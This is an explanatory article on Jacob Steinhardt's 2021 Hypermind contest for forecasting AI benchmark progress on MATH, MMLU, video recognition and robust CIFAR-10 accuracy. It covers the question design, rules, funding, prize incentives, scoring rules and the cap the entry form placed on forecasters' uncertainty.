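# Jacob Steinhardt's 2021 Hypermind contest on AI benchmark progress: setup and question design

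## What was the contest, and why was it run?

In August 2021 a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, opened a prize contest for predicting how fast artificial intelligence would improve. Jacob Steinhardt, who led the group, is a statistics professor there and, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, previously worked for the AI company OpenAI and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The contest ran on the platform of Hypermind, a French and American company that combines many people's judgements into forecasts. Hypermind called the contest "Arising Intelligence" and offered about $30,000 in prizes.

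The contest had six questions. Four asked for the best score any AI system would have reached on a particular test: one of competition mathematics, one of exam questions up to professional level, one of recognising actions in videos, and one of classifying images altered to cause mistakes. The other two were about the computing power that countries and organisations would put into AI. Each question had four versions, for June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, so a complete entry consisted of 24 forecasts.

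### What a forecast contained

The four tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. The state of the art, or SOTA, is the best result anyone has reported on a benchmark by a given date, so it can never fall, and it rises only when somebody runs the test and publishes a better score. For example, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), several known techniques seemed likely by mid-2023 to raise scores on the exam benchmark, but nobody had formally documented the gain there, so they did not affect the question's resolution (how it was settled under its rules).

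Forecasters gave a probability distribution rather than a single number. Suppose the record on a benchmark is 40% and forecasters are asked what it will be in a year. One might put a 5% chance on a result below 42%, a 45% chance on 42% to 50%, a 45% chance on 50% to 65%, and a 5% chance on anything higher. The median of this distribution is 50%, and people often use a summary figure like the median as the point forecast. The range from 42% to 65% is a 90% credible interval, meaning the forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that it contains the true answer. If the record turns out to be 60%, the point forecast was ten points too low, but the result was still inside the interval. If it turns out to be 80%, the result was far above the interval, in a range the forecaster had given only a 5% chance.

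One such miss proves little, because a forecaster whose 90% intervals never miss is making them too wide. Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often things happen, so over many questions about nine in ten results should fall inside the 90% intervals. If the four questions were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still see two or more misses about 5% of the time. They probably weren't independent, because a single new language model can raise the mathematics and exam records together. Forecasts for different years are also linked, since a jump in a record in 2022 carries over to 2023. The sixteen benchmark forecasts therefore give much less evidence about calibration than sixteen independent forecasts would.

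Forecasts need to be informative as well as calibrated. Someone who answers "between 0% and 100%" is always right but has given no information. A good forecaster makes the interval as narrow as the evidence allows but no narrower, and Steinhardt thinks most novices make it too narrow.

### Why ask a crowd?

The closest thing to a stated reason for the contest is a general comment in *Jacob Noah Steinhardt*, a Future of Life Institute profile. In it, Steinhardt expects AI to transform society in the coming decades, and possibly to automate and then surpass almost all human labour. For that to go well, Steinhardt writes, "we need better forecasting of AI capabilities", along with better ways to understand and align AI systems and a community of people ready to use them. The passages that Steinhardt later quoted from the August 2021 announcement are about the forecasts and don't give a reason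 for holding the contest.

A contest is one way to record such forecasts. AI researchers shared much of what they believed about future progress in conversation, where nobody wrote down probabilities or checked them later. *AI forecasting two years in* contrasts informal hallway remarks with formal numerical predictions made with a little money at stake, and suggests that experts do better at the latter partly because they try harder.

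That explains the numbers and the prizes, but not why one would put the questions to a crowd of forecasters instead of a few AI specialists. Hypermind's co-founder Emile Servan-Schreiber made the case for crowds in an interview about an earlier contest, published by a French AI news site as ActuIA's *Forecasting the evolution of artificial intelligence*. Servan-Schreiber's example came from public health. Hypermind and Johns Hopkins University had asked several hundred professionals to predict the course of 19 infectious diseases. Individually the experts generally did no better than chance, Servan-Schreiber said, while their pooled forecast beat the best individuals. (This is a company founder describing the company's product, though the general effect is well known.)

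The theory behind it is a small piece of algebra that Servan-Schreiber credits to the social scientist Scott Page. Let $s_i$ be the individual estimates, $c$ their average and $\theta$ the truth. Then

$(c-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i-c)^2$

The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts, minus a term for how much they disagree. If two forecasters predict 45% and 55% and the truth is 52%, their squared errors are 49 and 9, which average 29. The disagreement term is 25, so the average forecast of 50% has a squared error of 4.

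Servan-Schreiber concludes from this that the more the experts disagree, the more likely their pooled opinion is to be the most reliable one. That seems too strong, because disagreement helps only if individual errors don't grow along with it, and on hard questions they usually do. Pooling also does almost nothing to correct a mistake that everyone shares, which matters more for a contest about AI. If the truth in the example is 80%, the crowd's forecast is still thirty points off. Its squared error is 900, which is lower than the individual average of 925, as the formula guarantees, but only slightly.

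### The rounds

The first round appears to have stayed open until about the end of September 2021. The forecaster Eli Lifland published a write-up of the contest on September 26, according to Lifland's LessWrong post list, and thought at the time that anyone could still enter. For forecasters in this round, the first resolution date was about nine months away and the last was nearly four years away.

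After the first resolution, on June 30, 2022, Hypermind took new forecasts for the remaining years. This round was under way by mid-July, when Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* compared the crowd's current medians with his own predictions. That month, Lifland's *Personal forecasting retrospective* linked to both previous and updated forecasts. The round closed on August 14, 2022.

There are two sets of Hypermind forecasts for June 30, 2023, one made almost two years before that date and one made ten and a half months before. *AI forecasting two years in* scores the second. Anyone citing Hypermind's 2023 forecasts should specify the round, since the later forecasters had seen the first year's results. The two sets may overlap, however. A participant who commented on Steinhardt's review asked whether the 2023 figures also included old forecasts that nobody had updated, which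 might explain some of the crowd's poor accuracy.

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public questions, also posted its own versions of the contest questions after the 2022 results came in. Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, on the exam benchmark, explains that the first result fell well outside the Hypermind forecasters' intervals and that the new question was meant to collect updated forecasts. Steinhardt's July 2022 predictions followed the Metaculus questions, so he was both forecasting the answers and ruling on them. He called this "perhaps a bit sketchy" but expected the answer to be unambiguous in most cases. That is a fair expectation for a published record score, as long as everyone agrees which systems are eligible.

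### Who paid

Steinhardt has said in an online discussion that Open Philanthropy funded the forecasts. He guessed that the funding mainly affected the choice of platform, and that without it the group would have gone to Good Judgment instead of Hypermind. Good Judgment is known for its "superforecasters", generalists with strong track records. Steinhardt thought it might be interesting to look at how the two companies' forecasters differ. A different pool of forecasters could have produced different forecasts from the same questions.

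It is less clear which payment funded the contest. Another participant in that discussion had searched Open Philanthropy's grants for Steinhardt's name and for Berkeley and found nothing that fitted. Steinhardt supposed that the money had gone directly to Hypermind. Open Philanthropy's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting* records what may be that payment, a $147,180 contract awarded to Hypermind in March 2021 "to support forecasts on AI development". The date fits, since the contest opened five months later, but the page doesn't mention Steinhardt, Berkeley or any of the questions.

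The sum is also almost five times the prize money. The difference could have covered running the platform and recruiting forecasters, but the contract may also have covered other work. Open Philanthropy says on the same page that it typically doesn't publish contracts of this kind, so a different, unpublished contract could have paid for the contest. The published contract probably funded the contest, but this is unconfirmed.

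A second contract from the same month is easier to match to a contest. Good Ventures' *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament* lists $121,124 for Hypermind to work with Metaculus on a tournament with the same four themes as a contest other than Steinhardt's: hardware and supercomputing, performance and benchmarks, research trends, and economic and financial impact.

### The earlier contest

Hypermind had run an earlier contest on AI progress a few months before Steinhardt's, from February 16 to April 9, 2021. The two are easy to confuse because both had Open Philanthropy funding and included questions on AI benchmarks. The earlier contest was open to anyone and, according to ActuIA's *Hypermind launches major forecasting competition on AI progress to 2023* (2021), had 26 questions and about $7,000 in prizes. Servan-Schreiber said its aim was to find out whether collective intelligence could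 make credible forecasts for 2023 and 2030, in a field where sceptics kept being wrong about what AI would never do and enthusiasts usually predicted advances far too early.

The contest was probably part of a larger project. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 111 questions that Open Philanthropy had commissioned from Metaculus and that ran in parallel on Hypermind. Of these, 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Overall, the Metaculus forecasts showed no bias towards fast or slow progress, but forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing hardware and in the number of research papers.

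Prieto looked only at the Metaculus forecasts, so the analysis doesn't show how Hypermind's crowd did on the same questions. It does suggest that a contest made up mostly of benchmark questions, like Steinhardt's, gives a different impression of forecasters than a broader contest would, because a crowd that seems too cautious about AI on benchmarks may seem too bold on other kinds of questions.

### The two questions on computing power

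Steinhardt's contest also included two questions of another kind. One compared how much computing power machine-learning experiments used in China and the United States. In 2021 the American experiments used about six times as much. The crowd expected China's to use more by 2025, while Lifland's median forecast was that the United States would still lead, by a smaller margin.

The other question depended on how quickly the computing power used in AI experiments would grow. *AI and Compute*, a 2018 OpenAI analysis, had found that the amount used in the largest training runs was doubling roughly every 3.5 months. Lifland was less confident than the crowd that anything close to this pace would last, mainly because a Metaculus user had argued that companies could not keep raising their spending on experiments for much longer without hitting limits.

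If the computing used in experiments doubles every 3.5 months, it grows about elevenfold in a year and about 13,000-fold in four years. Even if the price of computing halved every two years, spending would have to rise more than 3,000-fold in those four years, and the successor to a $5 million experiment in 2021 would cost around $17 billion in 2025.

Lifland was not especially certain about the slowdown. Lifland wanted to enter a forecast with a lower mean than the crowd's but more probability on extremely high values, and Hypermind's entry form couldn't produce that distribution.

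Doubting the fast growth rate is also a reason to doubt that China would overtake, whether or not Lifland had this in mind. If computing power doubles every 3.5 months, a sixfold lead amounts to only nine months of growth, which China could plausibly make up by 2025. If it doubles once a year, the same lead amounts to more than two and a half years of growth.

It is much less clear how well the crowd and Lifland did on these questions than on the benchmarks. Steinhardt set both questions aside when he reviewed the first year's results, and the 2023 review covers only the mathematics and exam benchmarks.

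## What did the four benchmark questions ask, and why these benchmarks?

All four benchmark questions measured progress by the highest accuracy of any AI system whose result counted under the question's rules. AI systems had further to go on some tests than on others. In August 2021, the best system got about 7% of the mathematics problems right, while the best ones on the video and image tests were right about two-thirds of the time.

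### MATH

The mathematics benchmark is MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, split into 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and have difficulty levels from 1 to 5. In one of them, Tom owns three yellow marbles that look the same, plus one each in red, green and blue, and the solver has to work out how many different groups of two he can choose. (The answer is 7: one group of two yellows, and six with two different colours.)

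A model has to write its own answer instead of choosing from a list, so guessing hardly helps. A program then compares only the final answer with the correct one, treating 0.5 and 1/2 as the same. A model can therefore get credit for a right answer even if its explanation is wrong.

The record of 6.9% belonged to a version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, that had been given extra training on mathematics exercises. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, did not get this extra training and scored only 5.2%, despite having more than 100 times as many parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). Even on the easiest problems, the GPT-2 model was right only about 15% of the time. Its overall score fell to 5.3% when it wrote out its working before answering, perhaps because an early mistake made the later steps wrong too.

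Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that if accuracy kept rising with model size at the rate they saw, a model would need about $10^{35}$ parameters to reach 40%, more than $10^{23}$ times as many as GPT-3. They called this impractical and concluded that progress would need new algorithms. In issue 240 of *Import AI*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark welcomed the dataset for its difficulty and thought AI was "a long, long way from solving it".

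To measure human performance, the researchers gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had one hour and had to calculate by hand. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right (40%), and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18. The other four got between 13 and 18. These figures are rough, because with only 20 problems a score of 40% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

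### MMLU

MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, is the exam benchmark, with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including history, law, medicine and physics. Students collected the questions from free online sources, such as practice material for the American medical licensing exam (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*). An easy question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, with 75, 76, 22 and 23 as the choices. A much harder one describes a patient with abnormal blood tests after thyroid surgery and asks which damaged blood vessel explains them.

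Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. A model that knew the answers to a third of the questions and guessed the rest would score 50%, so a score near 50% is less impressive than it looks.

Non-experts recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, averaged 34.5% on this test. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at 89.8%, using the scores of the top 5% of real exam-takers where they had them and educated guesses elsewhere. The estimate is for a hypothetical panel with a specialist in each subject, since nobody is an expert in all 57.

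The best score in the MMLU paper is 48.9%, from a question-answering model called UnifiedQA. GPT-3 got 43.9%. Lifland's write-up of the contest gave the record as 49.8%, which looks like 48.9% with two digits swapped.

However, the leaderboard in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* also lists a score of 53.9% for a fine-tuned GPT-3, meaning one trained further for the task. Hendrycks and colleagues had fine-tuned some smaller models partly on MMLU's own practice questions, and if GPT-3 was fine-tuned the same way, the contest's rules would have excluded its score. Steinhardt also left that score out when he calculated how fast MMLU scores had been rising. So 48.9% is probably the right starting point.

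### Something-Something v2

The video benchmark is named after the templates used to collect its clips. For *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense* (2017), Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues gave online workers templates such as "Putting something next to something" and had them film themselves performing the actions with objects of their choice. A model is given a clip a few seconds long and must pick the right template out of 174. The contest used the second version, which has 220,847 clips.

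This design was meant to prevent shortcuts. In many video datasets, a model can guess the action from a single frame, because a green field probably means football. Here the same shoe could appear in dozens of actions, and for some templates, such as "Pretending to pick something up", workers only pretended to act, so a model has to detect whether the object really moved. Mahdisoltani, Fleet and colleagues (2018), in *On the effectiveness of task granularity for transfer learning*, found that a network given only the middle frame of each clip was right 13% of the time, compared with about 51% for their best video model.

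In June 2021, *Video Swin Transformer* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2021) reported 69.6%, which appears to be the best result from before the contest. It beat the previous record by 0.9 points.

Steinhardt used a round figure of 90% for expert performance when he charted the forecasts. That fits the figures for MATH and MMLU, but human accuracy on the video benchmark is hard to estimate because some of the labels are ambiguous. A captioning model trained by Mahdisoltani and colleagues described one clip as piling coins up, when the official caption was "Stacking coins". A careful human could easily lose points in the same way.

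### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is an old set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, such as cats, frogs and trucks. Image classifiers had become very good at classifying them, so the contest question was about robust accuracy instead, meaning the share of images that a model still classifies correctly after small changes chosen to cause errors.

The definition is strict. As Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, explain, a model gets credit for an image only if it names the right class under every change that the rules allow. In the standard version for CIFAR-10, an attacker may shift each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3%. If $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th value on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit is

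$\max_i |\delta_i| \le \frac{8}{255}$

An attacker can change all 3,072 values in an image at once, each in whichever direction is most likely to cause a misclassification. The limit on each change is small enough that a person should still recognize what the image shows.

The contest question almost certainly used this limit, because the 66.6% that Steinhardt later gave as the June 2022 record matches the top RobustBench score for changes of this size. That score, 66.56%, dates from March 2021, so it was already the record when the contest opened. The same model was right on 92% of unaltered images. RobustBench remains the most widely used benchmark of its kind, according to *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much accuracy robust models lose on unaltered images.

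Nobody can try every permitted change to an image, so researchers attack the model and count the images it still classifies correctly. RobustBench runs four attacks in a row, each on the images still classified correctly after the earlier ones. The resulting score is an upper bound on the model's robustness, since a better attack might cause more errors. So unlike records on the other three benchmarks, a robustness record can go down after publication if somebody finds a better attack on the record-holding model.

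### Which results counted

Metaculus copied Hypermind's rules word for word into its own MMLU question and into its *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), which opened on July 4 that year. Steinhardt quoted both sets of rules that month. His later posts don't quote the rules for the video and image questions, so it is unclear which training data, if any, those rules prohibited.

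For both MATH and MMLU, a result counted if it appeared in a published paper, including a preprint, or if an industry lab announced it officially, for instance in a blog post or press release. The lab didn't have to release the model. This allowed the questions to cover the strongest systems, which were often private, but it also meant that the only evidence for a record could be a company's own claim.

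The two tests had different rules on training data. On MATH, a model could train on anything except the test set, including the 7,500 training problems. On MMLU, the rules barred models "specifically trained on data from the MMLU dataset", which covers the practice questions too. The MMLU questions came from public web pages, so a language model trained on web text may well have been trained on some of them. The word "specifically" seems to allow this accidental exposure, whereas the MATH rule, read literally, prohibits any training on test problems.

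The rules also left doubtful cases on MATH to Steinhardt's "expert judgement" but those on MMLU to a public leaderboard. If that leaderboard included the fine-tuned GPT-3 in 2021, using it to settle a doubtful case could have meant accepting a score that the rules excluded.

### Could a model use a calculator?

The MATH rules let a model use "scratch space", meaning it could write out its working before answering. They didn't mention calculators or running code.

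In August 2023, after the second resolution date, a paper reported 84.3% on MATH with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. A reader of Steinhardt's 2023 review brought it up, and someone who had helped collect the dataset's human scores replied that it wouldn't count. This person said that the questions were meant to be answered without a calculator, that the competitions ban calculators, and that the human test-takers hadn't had one. Many problems from one of the harder competitions also become much easier with a computer, because a short script can try 1,000 answers and find the one that works. The test would then measure script-writing more than problem-solving.

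Another commenter thought that tools should count because AI systems will use them in practice, and argued that a model could in theory contain its own calculator. The reply was that exams ban calculators without banning mental arithmetic. It seems right that a model with tools is clearly different from one without, but both are worth forecasting.

The harder problem is that forecasters needed to know whether they were forecasting scores with or without calculators. The dataset's defender pointed to a comment from early 2022, but it was under a different question, on Metaculus, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021). That question opened in December 2021, after the first round of Hypermind forecasts was over. Steinhardt doesn't seem to have had the ban in mind in July 2022, when he listed calculators in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* among the ways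 to raise the MATH record. He estimated that calculation errors were lowering the leading model's score by around 15 points. He gave about a 50% chance that someone would try a calculator within a year, provided that at least one industry lab published a paper on mathematics.

The question's wording seems to allow a model with a calculator, but the rules left ambiguous cases to Steinhardt, so he could have ruled either way. The 84.3% result came too late to affect the 2023 answer, but one more sentence in the original question would have settled whether calculators were allowed.

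### A better score that didn't count

The rule on training data worked better. In 2023 the MATH record came from an OpenAI paper, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, in which a model wrote many solutions to each problem. One way to choose among them is a majority vote on the final answer. The researchers also trained a second model to check the solutions and pick the best one. By Steinhardt's account, this raised accuracy by about ten points, but he disqualified the higher score because the second model had trained on data that the rules didn't allow.

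The researchers moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into training and evaluated the model on the other 500, which it hadn't seen. The higher score may therefore have been a fair measure of what the system could do. But the rule barred any use of the test set, and Steinhardt applied it as written. Forecasters could have predicted that ruling from the text of the question, but they couldn't have predicted from it how he would treat calculators.

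### Why these four?

Steinhardt's later posts don't explain why his group chose these benchmarks. The group helped create two of them, MATH and MMLU, and Steinhardt co-authored both papers. He therefore knew the tests well, but he also ruled on doubtful results for MATH, a dataset he had helped create.

MATH and MMLU were hard, which was a clear advantage for a four-year contest. A question about the record in 2025 would be pointless if models were already close to 100% in 2022. Earlier language benchmarks had quickly become too easy. AI systems passed human scores on GLUE within a year of its release in 2018, and roughly matched them on a harder replacement about a year after its release.

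When the group released MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because its problems were so far beyond existing models. Steinhardt was "somewhat worried" about this himself. If the criticism had been right, the best forecast would have been a single-digit score every year, and people would have learned little from the question.

Three of the benchmarks measure what AI systems can do, and the fourth measures how well they hold up when someone tries to fool them. Steinhardt treats this robustness as a safety property, and in 2022 he took the slow progress on it as a worrying sign that safety was falling behind. One benchmark is limited evidence for that conclusion. Croce and colleagues describe resistance to tiny changes to an image as necessary for robustness but not sufficient. Small image classifiers are also very different from the language models tested on MATH and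 MMLU, so slow progress on the robustness benchmark is weak evidence about whether those models were becoming safer.

### Lifland's criticism

A percentage on a fixed date is easy to score, which is the design's main strength, but the answer also depends on when papers are published. Steinhardt counted six language models with broad record-setting results since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive at random at that rate, the chance of none in a given year is $e^{-1.7}$, or 18%. He guessed that major papers on mathematics were rarer, at about 1.1 a year, which gives a 33% chance of none. Taking both into account, he thought there was a 12% chance that the MATH record would hardly move in the following year. In the contest's first year, the paper that broke the MATH record came out on the deadline itself, and a one-day delay would have led to a very different answer.

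Lifland complained instead that the questions seemed largely to test how well people could extend a trend line and put a distribution around it. This is fair for two of the four. Something-Something v2 had gone from about 51% in 2018 to 69.6% in 2021, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had risen by 0.7 points between October 2020 and March 2021. Extending those trends would have helped a forecaster a lot. MATH had no trend over time to extend. The only paper on it reported a handful of low scores, and its one trend line, for model size, implied that 40% was out of reach. To do well on that question, forecasters had to think about what researchers might try next.

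As an alternative, Lifland suggested asking someone who expects transformative AI soon and someone who expects it much later to debate each other, and then writing questions about their most important disagreements. The answers would bear directly on who was right, but such questions are often harder to settle. A later survey by the group AI Digest moved partly toward questions of this kind. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, about half of its questions were on benchmarks related to AI research, and the rest were on real-world effects such as cyberattacks, companies' revenue and humans losing control of AI systems. Revenue is nearly as easy to score as a benchmark, but two people who disagree about AI could easily disagree about whether humans had lost control of a system.

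## Who forecast, and how were forecasts entered and rewarded?

As far as Lifland could tell, anyone who signed up with Hypermind could enter the contest. Steinhardt put the number of participants at 60 to 70, but Lifland reported finishing 70th of 146 on the 2022 leaderboard. Neither explains the difference. Perhaps each question attracted 60 to 70 people, many of whom answered only some of the six questions, but this is a guess.

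Lifland finished in the middle of the table, despite ranking ninth overall on Metaculus and first on INFER, another forecasting platform, in July 2022. One year's results are probably a poor measure of skill, since there were only six questions and Lifland, like the crowd, missed badly on two of them.

Hypermind also has a regular panel. Its website advertises "hundreds of vetted champion forecasters" who are rewarded only for their performance. Steinhardt described the participants as professionals who use methods such as base rates (how often similar things have happened before), and in *AI forecasting two years in* he called them "Hypermind superforecasters". That label is too generous if the contest was open to everyone, because some entrants may have had no track record. In September 2021, Lifland similarly argued that Steinhardt was deferring too much to a crowd that anyone could join.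 This was a reasonable worry, although the crowd's forecasts for MATH and MMLU turned out to be better than Lifland's lower ones.

Steinhardt later said the forecasters "seemed not super good at AI questions", or weren't trying hard enough. A participant who commented on his 2023 review thought Hypermind's forecasters were less informed than those in a 2022 tournament of AI experts and experienced generalists.

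This participant knew GPT-4's MMLU score many months before the public did, and so didn't answer the MMLU question. Another commenter objected that prediction markets should encourage insider trading because it makes forecasts more accurate. The participant replied that using the score would have broken an obligation to the company that shared it. That seems right, but such obligations limit what a public contest on AI progress can achieve. The people who know most about next year's record often work at the labs that will set it, or test models for them, and have agreed to keep that information confidential.

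### Prizes

The prizes totaled $30,000, or $5,000 for each of the six questions, spread over the four years. Hypermind set aside $3,000 for the 2022 forecasts and $12,000 for the 2025 forecasts, leaving $15,000 for 2023 and 2024. Larger prizes for later dates make sense because forecasters have to wait longer for the money.

Steinhardt calculated that the average participant would earn about $80 per benchmark, or $20 for each dated question. With 146 participants, the averages would be about $34 per benchmark and $9 per question. If Hypermind divided each year's money equally among the six questions, each 2022 question had a $500 prize pool, or about $8 each for 65 people. Each 2025 question had $2,000, or about $31 each, but nobody could collect it for almost four years.

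These sums may have bought little effort. A careful forecast for MATH meant at least reading the paper on it and checking how quickly AI had improved on earlier benchmarks. Someone who spent an hour on each dated question would have earned about $20 an hour on average, and Lifland has argued that important questions can need hours or even days of research. By comparison, Steinhardt paid Lifland's forecasting team, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for a single forecast of the MATH record in 2026. (The well-paid team was surprised by the progress too, so low pay can't be the whole explanation for the crowd's errors.)

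The incentive to work hard depends on how much more an accurate forecaster earns than a careless one, so the average prize is a poor measure of it. If everyone receives $20 whatever they predict, nobody has a financial reason to do research, while a $500 prize for the best forecast might persuade someone who expects to win to spend a day on it. It is unclear how steeply Hypermind's payments rose with accuracy.

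Hypermind's *Reasoned probabilities powered by collective intelligence*, an undated product page, describes another reward scheme for long-range questions, though there is no sign that this contest used it. The scheme pays small "drip" rewards at random times before the answer is known, using the current crowd forecast as a stand-in for the truth. This shortens the wait, but it would have suited this contest badly because anyone who correctly expected a huge jump on MATH would have lost money for disagreeing with the crowd.

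### Rewarding honest forecasts

According to Steinhardt, platforms typically pay professional forecasters under a proper scoring rule, which is a formula that gives people their best expected score when they report their true probabilities. Many simple formulas don't do this. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a score equal to the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Suppose you are asked for the chance of rolling a six with a fair die. If you honestly answer 1/6, your expected score is

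$\frac{1}{6}\cdot\frac{1}{6}+\frac{5}{6}\cdot\frac{5}{6}\approx 0.72$

If you answer 5% instead, your expected score is 0.80. The formula therefore pays you to exaggerate.

The logarithmic score fixes this by using the natural logarithm of the probability. The honest answer now has an expected score of about -0.45 and the exaggerated one about -0.54, where higher is better. For a question whose answer can be any number in a range, Metaculus uses the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true answer:

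$S=\ln p(x)$

Here $x$ is the result and $p$ is the curve, or probability density. A narrow curve is tall in the middle, so it scores well when the result is close to the middle and very badly when it isn't.

It is unclear which formula Hypermind used, so the following example is only an illustration. Two people forecast the MMLU record for June 2022 with normal distributions (bell curves) centred on 57.1%, which was the crowd's actual point forecast. One chooses a standard deviation of 3 points and the other chooses 6. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the logarithmic score is

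$S=-\ln(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$

| Result | Score with a standard deviation of 3 | Score with a standard deviation of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 58.1% | -2.1 | -2.7 |
| 67.5% | -8.0 | -4.2 |

If the result is 58.1%, the narrow forecast scores about 0.65 higher. If it is 67.5%, the actual record, the wide forecast scores about 3.8 higher. The narrow forecaster would need about six near-perfect results to make up for one miss of that size. The two forecasts score equally when the result is about 4 percentage points from the centre, so the choice between them depends on how likely the result is to fall further away than that.

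Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) explain in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that proper scoring rules encourage honesty when every forecaster's payment depends on their own score, but the incentives become distorted when only the top scorer wins. In a field of 146, a sensible forecast will rarely come first, so someone who wants the only prize may do better with a narrow, unusual forecast that is probably wrong but would win if it were right.

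Hypermind appears to have shared the money more widely than that, but sharing a fixed pool can also distort incentives. Even established platforms have gotten incentives wrong. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open and several related sites was not proper. Forecasters could sometimes expect a better score by entering a much higher probability than they believed.

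### Entering and combining forecasts

Three months before the contest opened, Hypermind's Servan-Schreiber and Balick (2021), in *Surprisingly-Popular Forecasting of Range Variables*, described how the company's platform handled numerical forecasts. Forecasters typed in numbers or moved sliders to set a curve's mode (the location of the peak), standard deviation, and skew, which makes one side longer than the other. The technical note is about an earlier contest, but the complaints about Steinhardt's contest are consistent with the use of a similar entry form.

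To combine the forecasts, the platform divided the range of possible answers into a few hundred narrow bins and worked out how much probability each person had put in each bin. It then added up everyone's probabilities bin by bin and rescaled the totals so that they summed to 1. With $n$ forecasters, the crowd's probability for bin $b$ is

$P(b)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(b)$

Hypermind could also give more weight to people with better records, though it is unclear whether it did so here.

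Averaging curves this way preserves disagreement between forecasters. If one person's forecast is centred on 50% and another's on 60%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points, the combined forecast has a mean of 55% and a standard deviation of about 7 points. The combined curve can therefore be wider than any individual curve. If the forecasters all expect roughly the same result, it is about as narrow as their individual curves.

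The note also describes an extra step, the "surprisingly popular" method. Participants also predict what the rest of the crowd will forecast, and the method gives more weight to answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The rationale is that a well-informed minority often knows that most people disagree with it, while the majority doesn't know the minority exists. In the earlier contest, Hypermind applied this method to forecasts from 59 people about AI in 2030.

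Steinhardt's contest probably didn't use this method. Hypermind's product page lists it as a separate option that allows immediate payment, with or without a true answer to check against. The contest had fixed dates and answers that anyone could look up, which fits Hypermind's ordinary option.

### The cap on uncertainty

The most serious complaint was that Hypermind capped the standard deviation, which limited how uncertain a forecaster could be. The cap varied from question to question for no reason Lifland could see. In September 2021 Lifland wanted to make every forecast substantially wider and advised readers to look mainly at the medians. The private notes on the MMLU forecast include the question "Why is the max SD so low???" The participant who commented in 2023 also remembered a cap that had "massively constrained some predictions".

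This undermines the scoring rule, which can reward honesty only if forecasters can enter what they believe. It may also affect the medians. Suppose a forecaster expects modest progress but sees a small chance of a huge jump, and can enter only a narrow, symmetrical curve. Under a logarithmic score, their best choice is to centre the curve on the mean of their beliefs, which the possible jump pulls above the median. The median they enter would then be higher than the one they believe. A setting for skew reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

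After the first results, Lifland estimated the cap's effect on the MMLU forecasts, giving a 40% chance that a wider forecast would have brought the true result inside the 90% interval. Lifland thought the same might be true of the crowd's forecast. This is plausible. A normal distribution centred on the crowd's 57.1% would have needed a standard deviation of at least 6.3 points for its 90% interval to reach the true result of 67.5%, and that isn't an absurd amount of uncertainty about a benchmark barely a year old.

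On MATH, by contrast, the crowd's point forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. A normal distribution centered on that forecast would have needed a standard deviation of almost 23 points to include the result in its 90% interval, and it would then have put 29% of its probability on scores below zero. Lifland hadn't reached the cap on this question, but wished for an option that Metaculus offered, a mixture of several curves, which would have made it easier to put more weight on high scores. Even with that option, Lifland thought there was a 90% chance that the result would have been above the top of the interval.

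Hypermind's form didn't let forecasters enter a mixture of distributions, which could have improved their scores a lot even when the 90% interval still missed the result. For example, a forecast centred on 12.7% with a standard deviation of 5 points gets a logarithmic score of about -31 if the result is 50.3%. Moving 10% of the probability into a flat layer between 20% and 60% raises that score to about -6, and lowers the score by only 0.1 if the result is below 20%. The top of the 90% interval is then about 40%, so 50.3% is still outside it.

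A better form wouldn't have made everyone's intervals wide enough, however. Metaculus let Lifland enter much more flexible forecasts, but Lifland's ranges there were still too narrow on average. On yes-or-no questions, almost all of Lifland's very confident predictions were right. Hypermind also reported in July 2026 that probabilities on its prediction markets differed from how often things happened by less than one percentage point on average. Traders there have the simpler task of judging the chances of separate outcomes, so their skill may not carry over to drawing curves.

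### What forecasters saw

The 2023 commenter also criticized the form for displaying the current value for each question. They called this a nice feature in general but suspected that it had anchored less informed forecasters, keeping their forecasts too close to the displayed number. On MATH, that number would have been about 7%.

This could explain some of the caution about MATH and MMLU, but the evidence is weak. A good forecaster would look up the current record anyway. The crowd also expected too much progress on robust accuracy, where an anchor should have lowered its forecast and made it more accurate.

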